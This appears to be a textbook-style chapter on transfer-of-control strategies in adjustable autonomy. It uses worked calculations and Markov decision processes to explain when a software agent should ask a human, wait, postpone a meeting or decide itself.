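A transfer-of-control strategy is also narrower than a contingency plan, which can cover any event that might disrupt a task, such as a closed bridge on the way to a fire. The strategy covers only who makes a decision and when. It moves to the next step only because nobody has made the decision yet, and by then the team has usually lost something by waiting.

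### Three functions of time

To compare strategies that contain no coordination changes, the agent needs three functions of the time t since it first transferred control.

*Expected decision quality*, Q(t), is the average value of the decision that a party would make at time t, taking its possible errors into account. In the earlier example of the 3 pm meeting, the agent's decision had a quality of 1, and the decision of a user who always answers correctly had a quality of 8.2. Quality can change over time. An hour before the meeting, users may not yet know whether they will make it, and the agent may learn more from the next GPS reading. Qₕ is the human's decision quality and Qₐ is the agent's.

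*Response probability* is the chance that the party in control answers by a given time. Scerri and colleagues described it with a density, P(t), the chance per minute of an answer at time t, as judged from the start. If P(t) is 0.1 per minute around the third minute, the answer has about a 1 percent chance of arriving within a particular six seconds of that minute.

*Wait cost*, W(t), is the total loss to the team if the decision is still unmade at time t. It depends on the coordination constraints. Scerri and colleagues assumed that W(t) never falls and that it stops growing at some deadline, L, such as the time when everyone has given up waiting and gone home.

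### Adding up the possible outcomes

A decision made at time t is worth its quality minus the wait cost so far, Q(t) − W(t). The expected utility of a strategy is the average of this value over the possible decision times, weighted by their probability.

In this example, a user at a workstation replies after five minutes on average and is equally likely to reply in any minute. The user's decision is worth 15 and the agent's is worth 5. The wait cost is 0.3 × e^(0.3t), with t in minutes. It starts at 0.3 and doubles about every 2.3 minutes, reaching 1.3 after five minutes, 6.0 after ten and 121 after twenty. Scerri and colleagues used functions of the same shapes in a worked version of their model. They chose an exponential wait cost because long delays are much worse than short ones and because it keeps the mathematics simple. The values of 15, 5 and 0.3 are invented.

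A rough calculation for H(10)A needs only three cases:

- The user replies in the first five minutes, which has a probability of 0.632. The wait cost halfway through this period is 0.6, so the result is worth about 14.4.
- The user replies in the next five minutes, with a probability of 0.233. The wait cost is then about 2.8 and the result is worth 12.2.
- The user does not reply within ten minutes, with a probability of 0.135. The agent decides, and the result is worth 5 − 6.0 = −1.0.

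The expected utility is 0.632 × 14.4 + 0.233 × 12.2 − 0.135 × 1.0, or about 11.8. An integral is the same sum with the five-minute periods cut into ever shorter ones:

EU = ∫ (from 0 to ∞) P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt.

Here P and Q always refer to the party in control at time t, so a strategy with several steps needs one term for each step. If the agent decides at once, there is nothing to average:

EU(A) = Qₐ(0) − W(0).

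If it asks the user and never takes control back, there is one term for replies before the deadline and one for replies after it, when the wait cost no longer grows:

EU(H) = ∫ (from 0 to L) P(t) × [Qₕ(t) − W(t)] dt + ∫ (from L to ∞) P(t) × [Qₕ(t) − W(L)] dt.

If it takes control back at time T, the second term is the agent's own decision:

EU(HA) = ∫ (from 0 to T) P(t) × [Qₕ(t) − W(t)] dt + (chance of no reply by T) × [Qₐ(T) − W(T)].

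The table gives the results for three users who differ only in how quickly they reply. As before, the five-minute user is at a workstation and the 60-minute user has a handheld computer. The ten-minute user is new. For H, the wait cost stops growing after twenty minutes.

| Average time to reply | A | H | H(5)A | HA | Best hand-back time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.7 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 11.8 | 10.3 minutes |
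| 10 minutes | 4.7 | −9.4 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 4.7 | −76.8 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 2.05 minutes |

With the ten-minute user, an agent limited to one transfer would have an expected utility of −9.4 if it asked and 4.7 if it acted alone, so it would act alone and never use the better decision-maker. If it can take control back, asking has an expected utility of 8.4. Scerri and colleagues made the general point that a strategy lets an agent turn to someone who is very capable but often unavailable, which would be too risky if the transfer were final.

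### When to take control back

The *hand-back time*, T, is when the agent takes control back from a user who has not answered. Scerri and colleagues noted that one can find T by differentiating the expected utility and setting the result to zero.

Suppose the agent has waited until time T with no answer and is considering one more short moment. Waiting has a possible benefit: the answer may arrive, and the decision will then be better by the gap between the user's quality and the agent's. It also has a certain cost, because the wait cost grows a little whether or not the answer comes. The agent should therefore keep waiting as long as

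(rate of reply) × (Qₕ − Qₐ) > rate at which the wait cost grows.

The rate of reply is the chance per minute that a user *who has not answered yet* will answer. It equals P(T) divided by the chance of no reply by T. If the agent's own decision improves while it waits, the rate of that improvement also goes on the left-hand side.

For a user who is equally likely to reply in any minute, the density is r × e^(−rt), and the rate of reply is simply r, which is one divided by the average time to reply. A wait cost of w × e^(wt) grows at a rate of w² × e^(wt). If g is the gap in quality, the two sides are equal when r × g = w² × e^(wT), which gives

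T = (1/w) × ln(r × g / w²),

where ln is the natural logarithm. (The w is squared because in this cost function the same number sets both the starting level and the speed of growth.)

At the workstation, r is 0.2 and g is 10, so each minute of waiting brings an expected gain of 2. The wait cost grows by 0.09 a minute at first and by 0.40 a minute after five minutes. Its growth reaches 2 a minute at T = ln(0.2 × 10 / 0.09) / 0.3 = 10.3 minutes, by which time 87 percent of such users will have answered. With a five-minute limit, only 63 percent will have answered, and the agent will stop waiting when the expected gain from another minute is still five times the added wait cost.

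In the other 13 percent of cases, the agent decides when the wait cost has reached 6.7, which is more than its decision is worth. The team has lost that amount whatever the agent does next, so when to stop waiting depends only on how the wait cost grows, not on whether the total is negative. Stopping after ten minutes would change the expected utility by less than 0.01, while stopping after five would lower it by 1.4.

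With the handheld, r is 1/60, so a minute of waiting brings an expected gain of 0.17. After 2.05 minutes, when 3 percent of users will have answered, the wait cost rises faster than that. HA is then worth 4.79, against 4.70 for acting at once. These figures exclude the bother cost of interrupting the user. If that cost is 0.1, the agent should not ask.

The next table shows the expected utility for other hand-back times.

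| Hand-back time | Workstation | Handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| 2.05 minutes | 7.86 | 4.79 |
| 5 minutes | 10.44 | 4.51 |
| 10.3 minutes | 11.80 | 0.66 |
| 15 minutes | 11.07 | −15.04 |

A five-minute limit is too short for the workstation and too long for the handheld, where it does worse than not asking. The two errors are not equally serious. Compared with the best time for each device, the agent loses about 4 points if it takes control back after 2.05 minutes at the workstation or 10.3 minutes with the handheld, but almost 20 if it waits 15 minutes with the handheld. In their own version of the example, Scerri and colleagues found that expected utility depended as much on the hand-back time as on the quality of the user's decisions.

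The formula also shows that the best waiting time is much more sensitive to w, which sets how fast the group's losses grow, than to the quality gap or the rate of reply. Because the wait cost doubles every 2.3 minutes, doubling the quality gap or the rate of reply extends the best waiting time by only 2.3 minutes. An agent that wrongly thinks its user replies in ten minutes rather than five will therefore stop waiting at 8.0 minutes instead of 10.3, and lose little. At the workstation, by contrast, the best hand-back time is 30 minutes if w is 0.15 and less than three minutes if w is 0.6. A designer who can study only one of these quantities should therefore study w.

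If r × g is smaller than w², the formula gives a negative time, so the agent should decide at once. At the workstation, this happens only if the user's decision is less than 0.45 better than the agent's; with the handheld, the threshold is 5.4. Slow replies can therefore mean that the agent should not ask, even when the user would make a considerably better decision.

The rule accounts only for the next moment, so it can make the agent take control back too early. Suppose the user is driving, with a reply rate of 1/60 per minute, but will reach a desk in five minutes, when the rate will rise to 0.2. After 2.05 minutes the wait cost is growing faster than the expected gain, so an agent following the rule takes control back, for an expected utility of 4.79. Waiting from then until the user reaches the desk lowers the expected utility, but if the agent keeps waiting and takes control back at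 10.3 minutes, the expected utility is 7.93. When the reply rate can rise, or the growth of the wait cost can slow down, there may be more than one time at which the wait cost starts to grow faster than the expected gain. The agent then has to compare the total expected utility of stopping at each of these times.

### When one transfer is enough

An agent could find the best strategy by calculating the expected utility of every candidate. To shorten the search, Scerri and colleagues proved three results, called lemmas, about when a longer strategy is better. Lemma 1 concerns adding A to the end of a strategy that leaves control with someone else. Doing so raises the expected utility if, at some time t before the deadline,

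(expected wait cost if control stays with that party) − W(t) > Qₕ(t) − Qₐ(t).

The left-hand side is the team's expected further loss if the agent keeps waiting indefinitely. The right-hand side is what the team would gain from the better decision. If the expected loss ever exceeds the gain, the agent should plan to take control back. This becomes more likely when wait costs grow faster, when the user replies more slowly, or when the agent decides almost as well as the user.

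The lemma's printed formula weights the future wait costs by the density P, which describes the chances of an answer as they stood at the beginning. An agent that has already waited until time t should instead use the chances given that no answer has come so far. Scerri and colleagues' informal argument for the lemma, and the consequence they drew from it, both require these conditional chances.

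The lemma's less obvious converse is that an agent that was right to hand over control should never take it back if the rate of reply is constant and wait costs grow at a steady pace. Suppose the team loses 0.5 for every minute without a decision, and the user takes five minutes on average to reply. However long the agent has already waited, it can expect to wait another five minutes and lose another 2.5, which is less than the quality gap of 10. Waiting is therefore still worthwhile after an hour, even though the team has lost 30 by then.

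If the user takes an hour on average, the expected further loss is 30. This exceeds the gap from the start, so the agent should decide at once.

| Average time to reply | A | H(5)A | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5.0 | 9.7 | 12.5 |
| 60 minutes | 5.0 | 3.4 | −15.0 |

In both cases a single, final choice is best, and H(5)A falls between the two extremes. The one-shot approach can therefore be sound in principle, even in a team. In Electric Elves, users took two days on average to make the decision about presenting, which may come close to these conditions. If each day's delay lowers the value of the presentation by 1, because the speaker has less time to prepare, the expected loss is only 2, and the agent can leave the decision with its user. As the date approaches, however, each lost day probably does more harm than the one before, and the agent will need to set a time to take control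 back.

The assumption of a constant reply rate can also fail, because silence is often informative. Suppose the agent does not know whether its user is at a workstation or has only a handheld, and considers the two equally likely. At first, the average reply rate is 0.108 per minute, so waiting a minute brings an expected gain of 1.08 and a loss of 0.5. Users at workstations tend to answer early, so the longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that this user has only the handheld. After 8.2 minutes, the average rate has fallen to 0.05. The loss per minute is still 0.5, so the expected gain no longer exceeds it and the agent should take control back.

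Scerri and colleagues used rough estimates of the three functions to predict which strategies would work for meetings, where the harm from waiting grows at an increasing rate once people are in the room. H had a very low expected utility for every combination of user location and meeting importance. Most strategies would have to end with the agent deciding. No single strategy did reasonably well in all situations, so the agent would need to change its strategy when its user moved, for example, from a desk to a car.

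These predictions are a weak test of the model because the researchers already knew that endless waiting had failed and that a five-minute limit had caused errors, and their estimates came from the same office. But the calculation does explain why both designs failed, and it identifies conditions under which either would have been adequate.

### Asking a question without giving up the decision

In these strategies, the agent either keeps a decision or hands over all of it, but sometimes it lacks only one piece of information. Scerri and colleagues suggested that an agent might get input from a user without transferring full control. Michael Cheng and Robin Cohen developed this idea in a hybrid model in 2005, and *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users* (Jung, 2010) describes the model in detail.

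The hybrid has two kinds of transfer. In a *full transfer of control*, the agent asks someone to make the decision and waits until a set time, as before. In a *partial transfer of control*, it asks a question but keeps control of the decision. The plan then has a separate branch for each possible answer, for "I don't know" and for no reply in time. Each branch can include further transfers.

In Jung's example, Ed has to cancel a presentation to his group, and the agent must find a new time. The agent doesn't know whether the new time should be as early as possible or as convenient as possible for Ed, so it first asks Bob, the group's leader, which matters more. If Bob wants the meeting to be early, the agent can pick the time itself. If Bob puts Ed's convenience first, Ed will choose much better than the agent would, so the agent hands him the decision and takes it back if he doesn't answer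 by a set time. If Bob doesn't know or doesn't reply, the agent makes the best choice it can.

To find the expected utility of such a plan, the agent considers every path from the first question to a final decision:

EU = sum over all paths of (probability of the path) × (decision quality − wait cost − bother cost).

The bother cost is the total for everyone the agent has contacted along the path. Scerri and colleagues' integral does not include it. The table works through the example with invented numbers. The wait cost is 0.2 a minute, and the bother cost is 1 for asking Bob and 2 for handing the decision to Ed. Bob replies with a probability of 0.8, after two minutes on average, and the agent waits up to five minutes for him. Ed replies with a probability of 0.7, after four minutes on average, and the agent waits up to ten minutes for him.

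| Path | Probability | Decision quality | Wait cost | Bother cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob wants it early; agent decides | 0.400 | 12 | 0.4 | 1 | 10.6 |
| Bob favours Ed's convenience; Ed decides | 0.224 | 15 | 1.2 | 3 | 10.8 |
| Bob favours Ed's convenience; Ed is silent, agent decides | 0.096 | 6 | 2.4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Bob doesn't know; agent decides | 0.080 | 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 3.6 |
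| Bob is silent; agent decides | 0.200 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 3.0 |

The net values, weighted by their probabilities, add up to 7.6. Deciding at once would be worth 5. If the agent skipped Bob and went straight to Ed, Ed would sometimes choose the wrong kind of time because he wouldn't know the group's priority, so we assume that his decision would be worth 10 on average. The strategy Ed(10)A is then worth 0.7 × (10 − 0.8 − 2) + 0.3 × (5 − 2 − 2) = 5.3. Bob's answer is valuable mainly because it shows the agent who should decide. In the most likely case, the agent also doesn't have to bother Ed.

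Answering a question can also take a person less effort than making a decision, since stating a preference is usually easier than working out a plan. But letting the agent ask questions gives it many more plans to compare. Cheng's method generated all the possible strategies and chose the one with the highest expected utility. A question with two possible answers leads to four branches, counting "I don't know" and silence, so two such questions in a row can produce sixteen. The agent also needs a probability for each answer and an estimate of how well it would decide after hearing it.

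Emergency rooms leave little time for such a search, so *Reasoning about Interaction for Hospital Decision Making* (Jung, 2010) has the agent ask only one question: "Can you take over the decision making?" If a specialist says yes, control passes to that person. If a specialist doesn't reply in time, the agent asks the next one. If a specialist refuses, or nobody on the list replies, the agent makes a new plan with up-to-date information about who is available. The notation H(5)A does not distinguish a refusal from silence, but here the agent can act on a refusal without waiting out the rest of the five minutes. Most strategies in Electric Elves ended with the agent making the decision, whereas this list ends in another round of planning.

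## Changing the team's arrangements to gain time

In the strategies described so far, the meeting stays at three o'clock, and the agent can choose only who decides and how long to wait. An agent can also relieve the time pressure by making a coordination change, the D in HDHA. In Electric Elves, this usually meant postponing the meeting. An agent could choose between delays of different lengths or cancel the meeting, and users could also request a delay, which their agents announced to everyone else.

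Teams can also gain time by reordering tasks or swapping roles. If a speaker is missing, for example, the group can hear the second talk first or have someone else present. Scerri and colleagues also applied their notation to remotely operated robots studied by Michael Goodrich and colleagues. When a robot began to work out its own waypoints, they counted this as a coordination change because its operator no longer had to supply them.

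### Size and price

Scerri and colleagues described a coordination change by two numbers. Its *size* is how far it moves the team away from the deadline, and its *price* is a fixed loss to the team as soon as the agent makes the change. If the agent postpones the 3 pm meeting by fifteen minutes at 3 pm, the size is 15, and the wait cost then grows as slowly as it did at 2:45. The price is the disruption to everyone's afternoon. They estimated that prices in their office varied by a factor of about ten between meetings.

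An agent that waits without changing the arrangements avoids that cost, but the wait cost keeps growing at the same rate and the people in the room learn nothing. Silent waiting makes most sense when the meeting is still hours away and the user will soon have a better idea whether they can come.

A coordination change also differs from a change to the hand-back time, which the agent can make without telling anybody. Postponing the meeting moves the deadline at which the wait cost stops growing, and usually makes a later hand-back time sensible too. Postponing after that deadline has passed saves nothing.

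Describing a change by the time it gains and the penalty it carries suits postponements better than the other examples. Cancelling a meeting doesn't gain a set number of minutes, and swapping roles may change who can make the decision. Scerri and colleagues allowed for more complex models but used this one in their calculations.

### The utility of a strategy with one postponement

Suppose the agent asks its user at time 0 and, having had no answer, makes a coordination change of size v at time Δ. By then the team has already lost W(Δ). From then on, the wait cost grows as it would have grown v minutes earlier, so between Δ and a later time t the team loses a further W(t − v) − W(Δ − v). A decision made at time t is therefore worth

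Q(t) − W(Δ) − [W(t − v) − W(Δ − v)] − price.

Scerri and colleagues' article is inconsistent about the signs of the two terms in the square brackets. They are reversed in the running text, which would mean that the team gains by waiting longer, but correct in the equation for the whole strategy.

For HDHA, with the agent taking control back at time T, the expected utility has one term for replies before the postponement, one for replies after it, and one for the agent's own decision:

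EU(HDHA) = ∫ (from 0 to Δ) P(t) × [Qₕ(t) − W(t)] dt
+ ∫ (from Δ to T) P(t) × [Qₕ(t) − W(Δ) − W(t − v) + W(Δ − v) − price] dt
+ (chance of no reply by T) × [Qₐ(T) − W(Δ) − W(T − v) + W(Δ − v) − price].

In the earlier example, the user at a workstation replies after five minutes on average. The user's decision is worth 15, the agent's is worth 5, and the wait cost is 0.3 × e^(0.3t). If the user hasn't replied by minute 5, the agent postpones the meeting by ten minutes. This sets the clock for the wait cost back to −5, five minutes before the agent first asked.

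| Minutes since the agent asked | Wait cost without a postponement | Wait cost with a postponement at minute 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 27.0 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 121.0 | 7.3 |

The rule for taking control back stays the same, but the wait cost now reaches the critical rate of growth ten minutes later, so the best time to take control back moves from 10.3 minutes to 20.3. By then, 98 percent of such users will have answered, compared with 87 percent by 10.3 minutes.

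Without a postponement, the best strategy has an expected utility of 11.80. A postponement with no penalty would raise this to 13.68, a gain of 1.87 when calculated before rounding. The agent incurs the penalty only if the user is still silent at minute 5, which has a probability of 0.368, so postponing raises expected utility if the penalty is below 1.87 / 0.368, or about 5.1. With a penalty of 2, the strategy has an expected utility of 12.9.

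Looking ahead from minute 5 gives the same figure. Postponing raises the chance that the user will decide from 66 to 95 percent, which is worth 3.0. It also cuts the expected further wait cost from 2.8 to 0.7, which is worth 2.1.

The agent must choose when to postpone as well. If it holds off a moment longer, the user may reply and make the postponement unnecessary, but meanwhile the wait cost grows at the faster pace. It follows from the definition that the agent should postpone as soon as

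(growth of the wait cost now − growth just after postponing) > rate of reply × price.

In the example, this happens after 2.8 minutes if the penalty for postponing is 1, after 5.1 minutes if it is 2 and after 7.5 minutes if it is 4. Minute 5 is therefore close to the ideal time for a postponement with a penalty of 2. A more disruptive postponement should come later, when it is more likely to be needed.

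### When postponing is worth the price

Scerri and colleagues' Lemma 2 gives a condition for adding a coordination change to a strategy that has none. The change raises the expected utility if

(expected wait cost without it) − (expected wait cost with it) > price.

As written, the condition counts only savings in wait cost. If the agent postpones at minute 5 but still takes control back at 10.3 minutes, it saves 2.7. The postponement is worth the full 5.1 only if the agent also uses the extra time to wait for its user. If postponing reduces utility by 4, the agent should therefore postpone only if it also takes control back later. It is safer to compare the expected utility of the whole strategy with and without the change, using the best timing in each case, a method Scerri and colleagues also described.

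The value of a postponement depends strongly on how quickly the user replies. The next table varies only the reply speed and shows the value of a ten-minute postponement to an agent that has already waited five minutes without an answer.

| Average time to reply | Value of postponing |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.5 |
| 2 minutes | 1.7 |
| 5 minutes | 5.1 |
| 10 minutes | 5.1 |
| 20 minutes | 3.0 |
| 60 minutes | 0.7 |

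The value peaks at about 5.5 for a user who takes seven minutes on average. A very quick user will probably answer before the wait cost has grown much, so a postponement saves little, while a very slow user probably won't answer in the extra ten minutes either, in which case the team is disrupted for nothing. Scerri and colleagues also found that the value of D rose and then fell when they plotted it against the rate of reply. Planning a postponement from the start is even less worthwhile with a quick user, because fewer than one percent of users who average one minute keep the agent waiting for five.

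The shape of the wait cost matters just as much. Scerri and colleagues noted that a postponement is useful in fewer situations when wait costs grow more slowly. If the team loses a steady 0.5 for every minute without a decision, a postponement that moves the clock back ten minutes still leaves it losing 0.5 a minute, so the postponement is worth nothing in this model. It helps only if it returns the team to a time when each minute of waiting did less harm. That is often realistic for a meeting, since people who know it will start at 3:15 can go back to their desks.

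### How many times to postpone

If one postponement helps, the agent might consider a second or a third. According to Lemma 3, for any number K, there is some combination of wait costs, reply rates and decision qualities for which the best strategy has exactly K coordination changes.

In the example, the postponement at minute 5 means that the clock for the wait cost is back at 5 at minute 15. If the user is still silent and is as likely to reply in the next minute as before, the agent faces the same choice again. If postponing was worth a penalty of 2 the first time, it is worth the same penalty at minute 15 and again at minute 25. As long as the penalty and the chance of a reply stay constant and the user stays silent, there is no limit to the number of postponements.

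In practice, each delay annoys people more than the last. Suppose the penalty for delaying doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8. In this example, a ten-minute postponement by itself never gains more than 6.9, even if the agent saves it for the last moment before taking control back. The agent should therefore plan for at most two postponements, or only one if the second already carries a penalty of 8. A user's silence can have a similar effect, because an agent that comes to suspect the user is out of reach has less to gain from another ten minutes.

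A penalty that rises with each postponement also affects the choice between several short postponements and one long one. Suppose the agent wants to gain up to twenty minutes. It could postpone by five minutes up to four times, postponing again only if no reply has come. The penalties would be 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 10 if it used all four. Or it could postpone once by twenty minutes, with a penalty of 2 rather than 1 because a longer delay disrupts more of people's plans.

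| Average time to reply | Expected price of up to four short postponements | Price of one long postponement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.0 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 2.3 | 2 |
| 60 minutes | 8.5 | 2 |

Short postponements suit a user who is about to reply, because the agent can stop postponing when the answer comes. With a user who takes an hour, the agent will probably need all four. The penalty for waiting also climbs back up after each short postponement before the agent acts, which adds 0.8 to the expected loss for the five-minute user. If the penalty for postponing kept rising by 1 each time, the penalties for fifty postponements, about as many as one agent in Electric Elves made, would total 1,275.

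Scerri and colleagues reported that their later agents, which planned ahead, avoided this mistake by making one long postponement. As a further safeguard, the office model did not allow a fourth postponement of the same meeting.

Lengthening a single postponement brings quickly diminishing returns. For the five-minute user, the first ten minutes add 5.1, the next ten add 1.0, and the ten after that add less than 0.2. An agent that must choose a length in advance should therefore weigh the loss from each extra block of time against its shrinking gain.

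### Teammates who bear the price

A postponement mostly disrupts people who had no part in the choice, and the agent may be unable to see all of the disruption. Moving a meeting can force its attendees to move other meetings, whose attendees must then do the same. *Bumping Strategies for the Multiagent Agreement Problem* (Modi and Veloso, 2005) studied such chains in calendars run by software agents. One rule it examined let a meeting displace another only if the displaced meeting had fewer attendees. Even so, finding a time for a four-person meeting could displace up to nine others. Each of the three people invited might have to move a three-person meeting, and each of those might displace two meetings of two people.

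In their model, an agent did not tell anyone outside a meeting about it, so no single agent could easily see the whole chain. An agent that estimates the disruption from a postponement by counting the meeting's attendees may therefore underestimate it. It can make a better estimate if it knows how full people's calendars are. If one attendee has 90 percent of their slots taken and another has 40 percent, the probability that a given slot is free for both is about 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. In simulations of an organisation with 32 people, Modi and Veloso found that agents using estimates of this kind had significantly fewer scheduling failures than agents following simpler rules.

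Agents can also misjudge a postponement when several of them have absent users at the same meeting. Suppose two agents each calculate that a ten-minute postponement would add 5.1 to the value of their own decision, but that moving the meeting would subtract 6. Neither will postpone, although a single postponement would serve both decisions and add 10.2 if the gains add up. If moving the meeting subtracted only 4, both might postpone, and the meeting would move twice when once was enough. Scerri and colleagues left this problem to future work. They suggested that an agent might not ask its user if it expected another agent to delay the meeting anyway, or might keep waiting for an answer if it knew that another agent was going to wait too. Each agent would then have to predict the others' strategies, which makes planning much harder.

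### When the deadline cannot move

Announcing a delay doesn't extend some deadlines. If a fire is spreading towards a building, telling the team that the decision will come ten minutes late doesn't slow the fire. The agent can still ask earlier or take control back sooner. It may also be able to reorder its work so that less of it depends on the answer.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled this last option for AI agents that share one busy person. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period it can search its records for that information or do work that doesn't need it, and it can leave a question pending while it does either. If a search succeeds first, the agent withdraws the question. Suppose an agent has three periods of such work left, and the person has an even chance of being free to answer in any period. If the agent finishes the work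 before asking, the task takes five periods on average. If it asks at once and works while it waits, the average is 3.25. Having other work to do can therefore be a reason for an agent to ask before it needs the answer.

Every question also competes for the same person's attention. Wang and colleagues proved that planning each task separately cannot always produce the best overall plan, because which question the person should answer first depends on all the others waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible, and 18 to 31 percent below that of three standard rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a trial with language-model agents handling purchases. These results rest on favourable assumptions: one central program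 controls all the agents, the person's answers are always correct, and the program knows how likely each search is to succeed.

Aircraft in flight are a harder case because the situation changes while a question awaits an answer. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) extended transfer-of-control strategies to large teams of unmanned aircraft with only a few human operators. The decisions passed to the operators were about the coordination itself. A hypothetical example is whether to keep looking for an aircraft to search a distant area or to give up on the task.

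Nobody in such a team has a complete view of its coordination, so it is hard to tell which decisions would benefit from human judgement. The researchers therefore represented each piece of coordination work as a separate role, so that software could check whether a person's input might help. A mobile software agent then carried the decision around the group. It followed a strategy planned in advance, and either got an answer from a person or made the decision itself. Meanwhile, the rest of the team could keep working.

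Scerri, Sycara and Tambe presented initial results from a large number of aircraft working with a small number of people. They described the approach as a way to give people responsibility for key coordination decisions without letting slow responses put the coordination at risk. An answer can still be out of date when it arrives if the aircraft have moved on since the agent asked. This difficulty remains for current systems. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists slow responses and actions that may already be underway among the things an agent must consider when deciding whether to act, ask, wait or transfer control.

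## Turning the choice of strategy into a Markov decision process

The situation can change while an agent waits for an answer. For example, an office user may leave the desk for a car two minutes after the agent asks. A strategy such as H(8)A cannot respond to this, because its next step depends only on how long the agent has waited. Scerri and colleagues therefore needed a mechanism that chose each step based on the current situation, planned ahead for replies that might not come, and weighed decision quality against the costs of waiting and of coordination changes. They chose a Markov decision process because its solution gives an action for every state rather than one sequence of steps.

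Such a policy can contain many strategies. The agent in effect follows one while the user stays at the desk, and if the user leaves, it continues with the steps of another.

### States, actions and rewards

The most general version of the model leaves out everything specific to meetings. A state records who has control, whether anyone has replied, and the time, which runs in steps from 0 to the deadline. In each state, the agent can wait, make a coordination change, or transfer control to any party, including itself. The process ends when a party replies or the deadline arrives.

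| Action at time k | What may follow | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer control to a party | That party replies by time k + 1 | Chance of a reply in this period | Expected quality of that party's decision |
| | Nobody replies by time k + 1 | The remaining probability | −[W(k + 1) − W(k)] |
| Wait | The party already in control replies by time k + 1 | Chance of a reply in this period | Expected quality of that party's decision |
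| | Nobody replies by time k + 1 | The remaining probability | −[W(k + 1) − W(k)] |
| Coordination change (D) | The clock goes back by the size of the change, and the same party keeps control | 1 | −price |

(The article prints the wait costs and the price as positive numbers in its table of rewards, but they are losses.)

Once the agent has asked its user, waiting leaves control where it is. In this version, asking the same person again has the same effect as waiting. The two differ only when contacting someone carries its own penalty.

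The losses for successive periods add up to the total wait cost so far. When a coordination change returns the team to an earlier period, the team incurs some of the earlier, smaller losses again. The formula for HDHA treats a postponement the same way. Scerri and colleagues concluded that a policy with the highest expected reward corresponds exactly to an optimal transfer-of-control strategy.

For this to hold, the chance of a reply in each period must be conditional on the user not having replied yet. Their table instead uses the probability density calculated from the moment the agent asks, which is the same mistake as in Lemma 1. If a user takes five minutes to reply on average, the chance of a reply in the eleventh minute is 2.5 percent when the agent asks, but 18 percent once ten minutes have passed without a reply, so an agent that still used 2.5 percent at minute ten would give up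 too early.

If the rate of reply is constant, the chance of a reply is the same in every period, and the state doesn't need to include how long ago the agent asked. If silence is informative, the state must include that time. A similar problem arises in Wang and colleagues' model of agents that search records for missing information. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the information is in the records, and each search has a 60 percent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success, the second 17 percent and the third 8 percent. The state includes the number of failed searches, which is all the agent needs to remember about them.

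### A small case, solved backwards

In an invented example, time runs from 0 to 3, and the agent must decide at time 3 if the user hasn't already done so. In each period, the user replies with probability 0.4. The user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. The team loses value only in periods without a reply: 0.5 if the period begins at time 0, 1.5 at time 1 and 4 at time 2. The agent decides instantly.

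The calculation starts at the end. At time 3 the agent can only act, which is worth 6. At time 2, asking brings a decision worth 10 with a probability of 0.4. Otherwise the team loses 4 and the agent acts at time 3:

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−4 + 6) = 5.2.

Acting at time 2 is worth 6, so the agent should act, and reaching time 2 without a reply is therefore worth 6. This figure goes into the calculation for time 1:

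0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1.5 + 6) = 6.7.

Here asking is better. The figure of 6.7 then goes into the calculation for time 0:

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−0.5 + 6.7) = 7.72.

| Time, with no reply so far | Act | Ask | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7.72 | Ask |
| 1 | 6 | 6.70 | Ask |
| 2 | 6 | 5.20 | Act |
| 3 | 6 | – | Act |

The best plan is to ask, ask again and then act. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives the same value, 7.72. The user replies in the first period with probability 0.4, for a result worth 10, and in the second with probability 0.24, for a result worth 9.5. With the remaining probability of 0.36, the agent decides after the team has lost 2, for a result worth 4.

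Working backwards means the agent doesn't have to list whole plans. Each extra period adds one state to this table but multiplies the number of possible action sequences. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the general method, *backward induction*, for problems with a fixed number of steps, where the best rule usually changes from one step to the next. In this example, the agent should ask at time 1 and act at time 2 because the penalty for waiting is higher by then, even though the user is equally likely to reply in every period and would decide equally well.

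The agent can now make one coordination change, which moves the clock back one period and reduces the agent's reward by 0.5. The state must include whether the agent has used this change. The values in the first table apply once the agent has used it, and the next table gives the values while it is still available.

| Time, with no reply so far | Act | Ask | Delay | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
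| 0 | 6 | 8.03 | – | Ask |
| 1 | 6 | 6.82 | 7.22 | Delay |
| 2 | 6 | 5.20 | 6.20 | Delay |
| 3 | 6 | – | – | Act |

At time 1, delaying returns the agent to time 0 with no further delay available, which is worth 7.72 − 0.5 = 7.22. The best plan is now to ask, delay, ask, ask and act, with an expected utility of 8.03. The chance that the user makes the decision rises from 64 to 78 percent. An agent that follows this plan never reaches time 2 with the delay unused, but the policy also covers that state, which would matter if, for example, a fault had stopped the agent from delaying earlier.

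The delay's value depends on when the agent uses it. At time 1, it moves the agent from a position worth 6.70 to one worth 7.72, so it is worthwhile if its utility penalty is below 1.02. Above that penalty, the plan no longer includes the delay, and the expected utility is 7.72 again. At time 2, the gain is only 0.70. With a penalty of 0.9, an agent should therefore delay at time 1 but act if it has already reached time 2.

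The abstract model does not record earlier coordination changes, so the penalty cannot rise with each one. With a fixed penalty of 0.5 per change, the best policy in the example is to alternate between asking and delaying as long as the user is silent, much like the agent that delayed one meeting almost 50 times.

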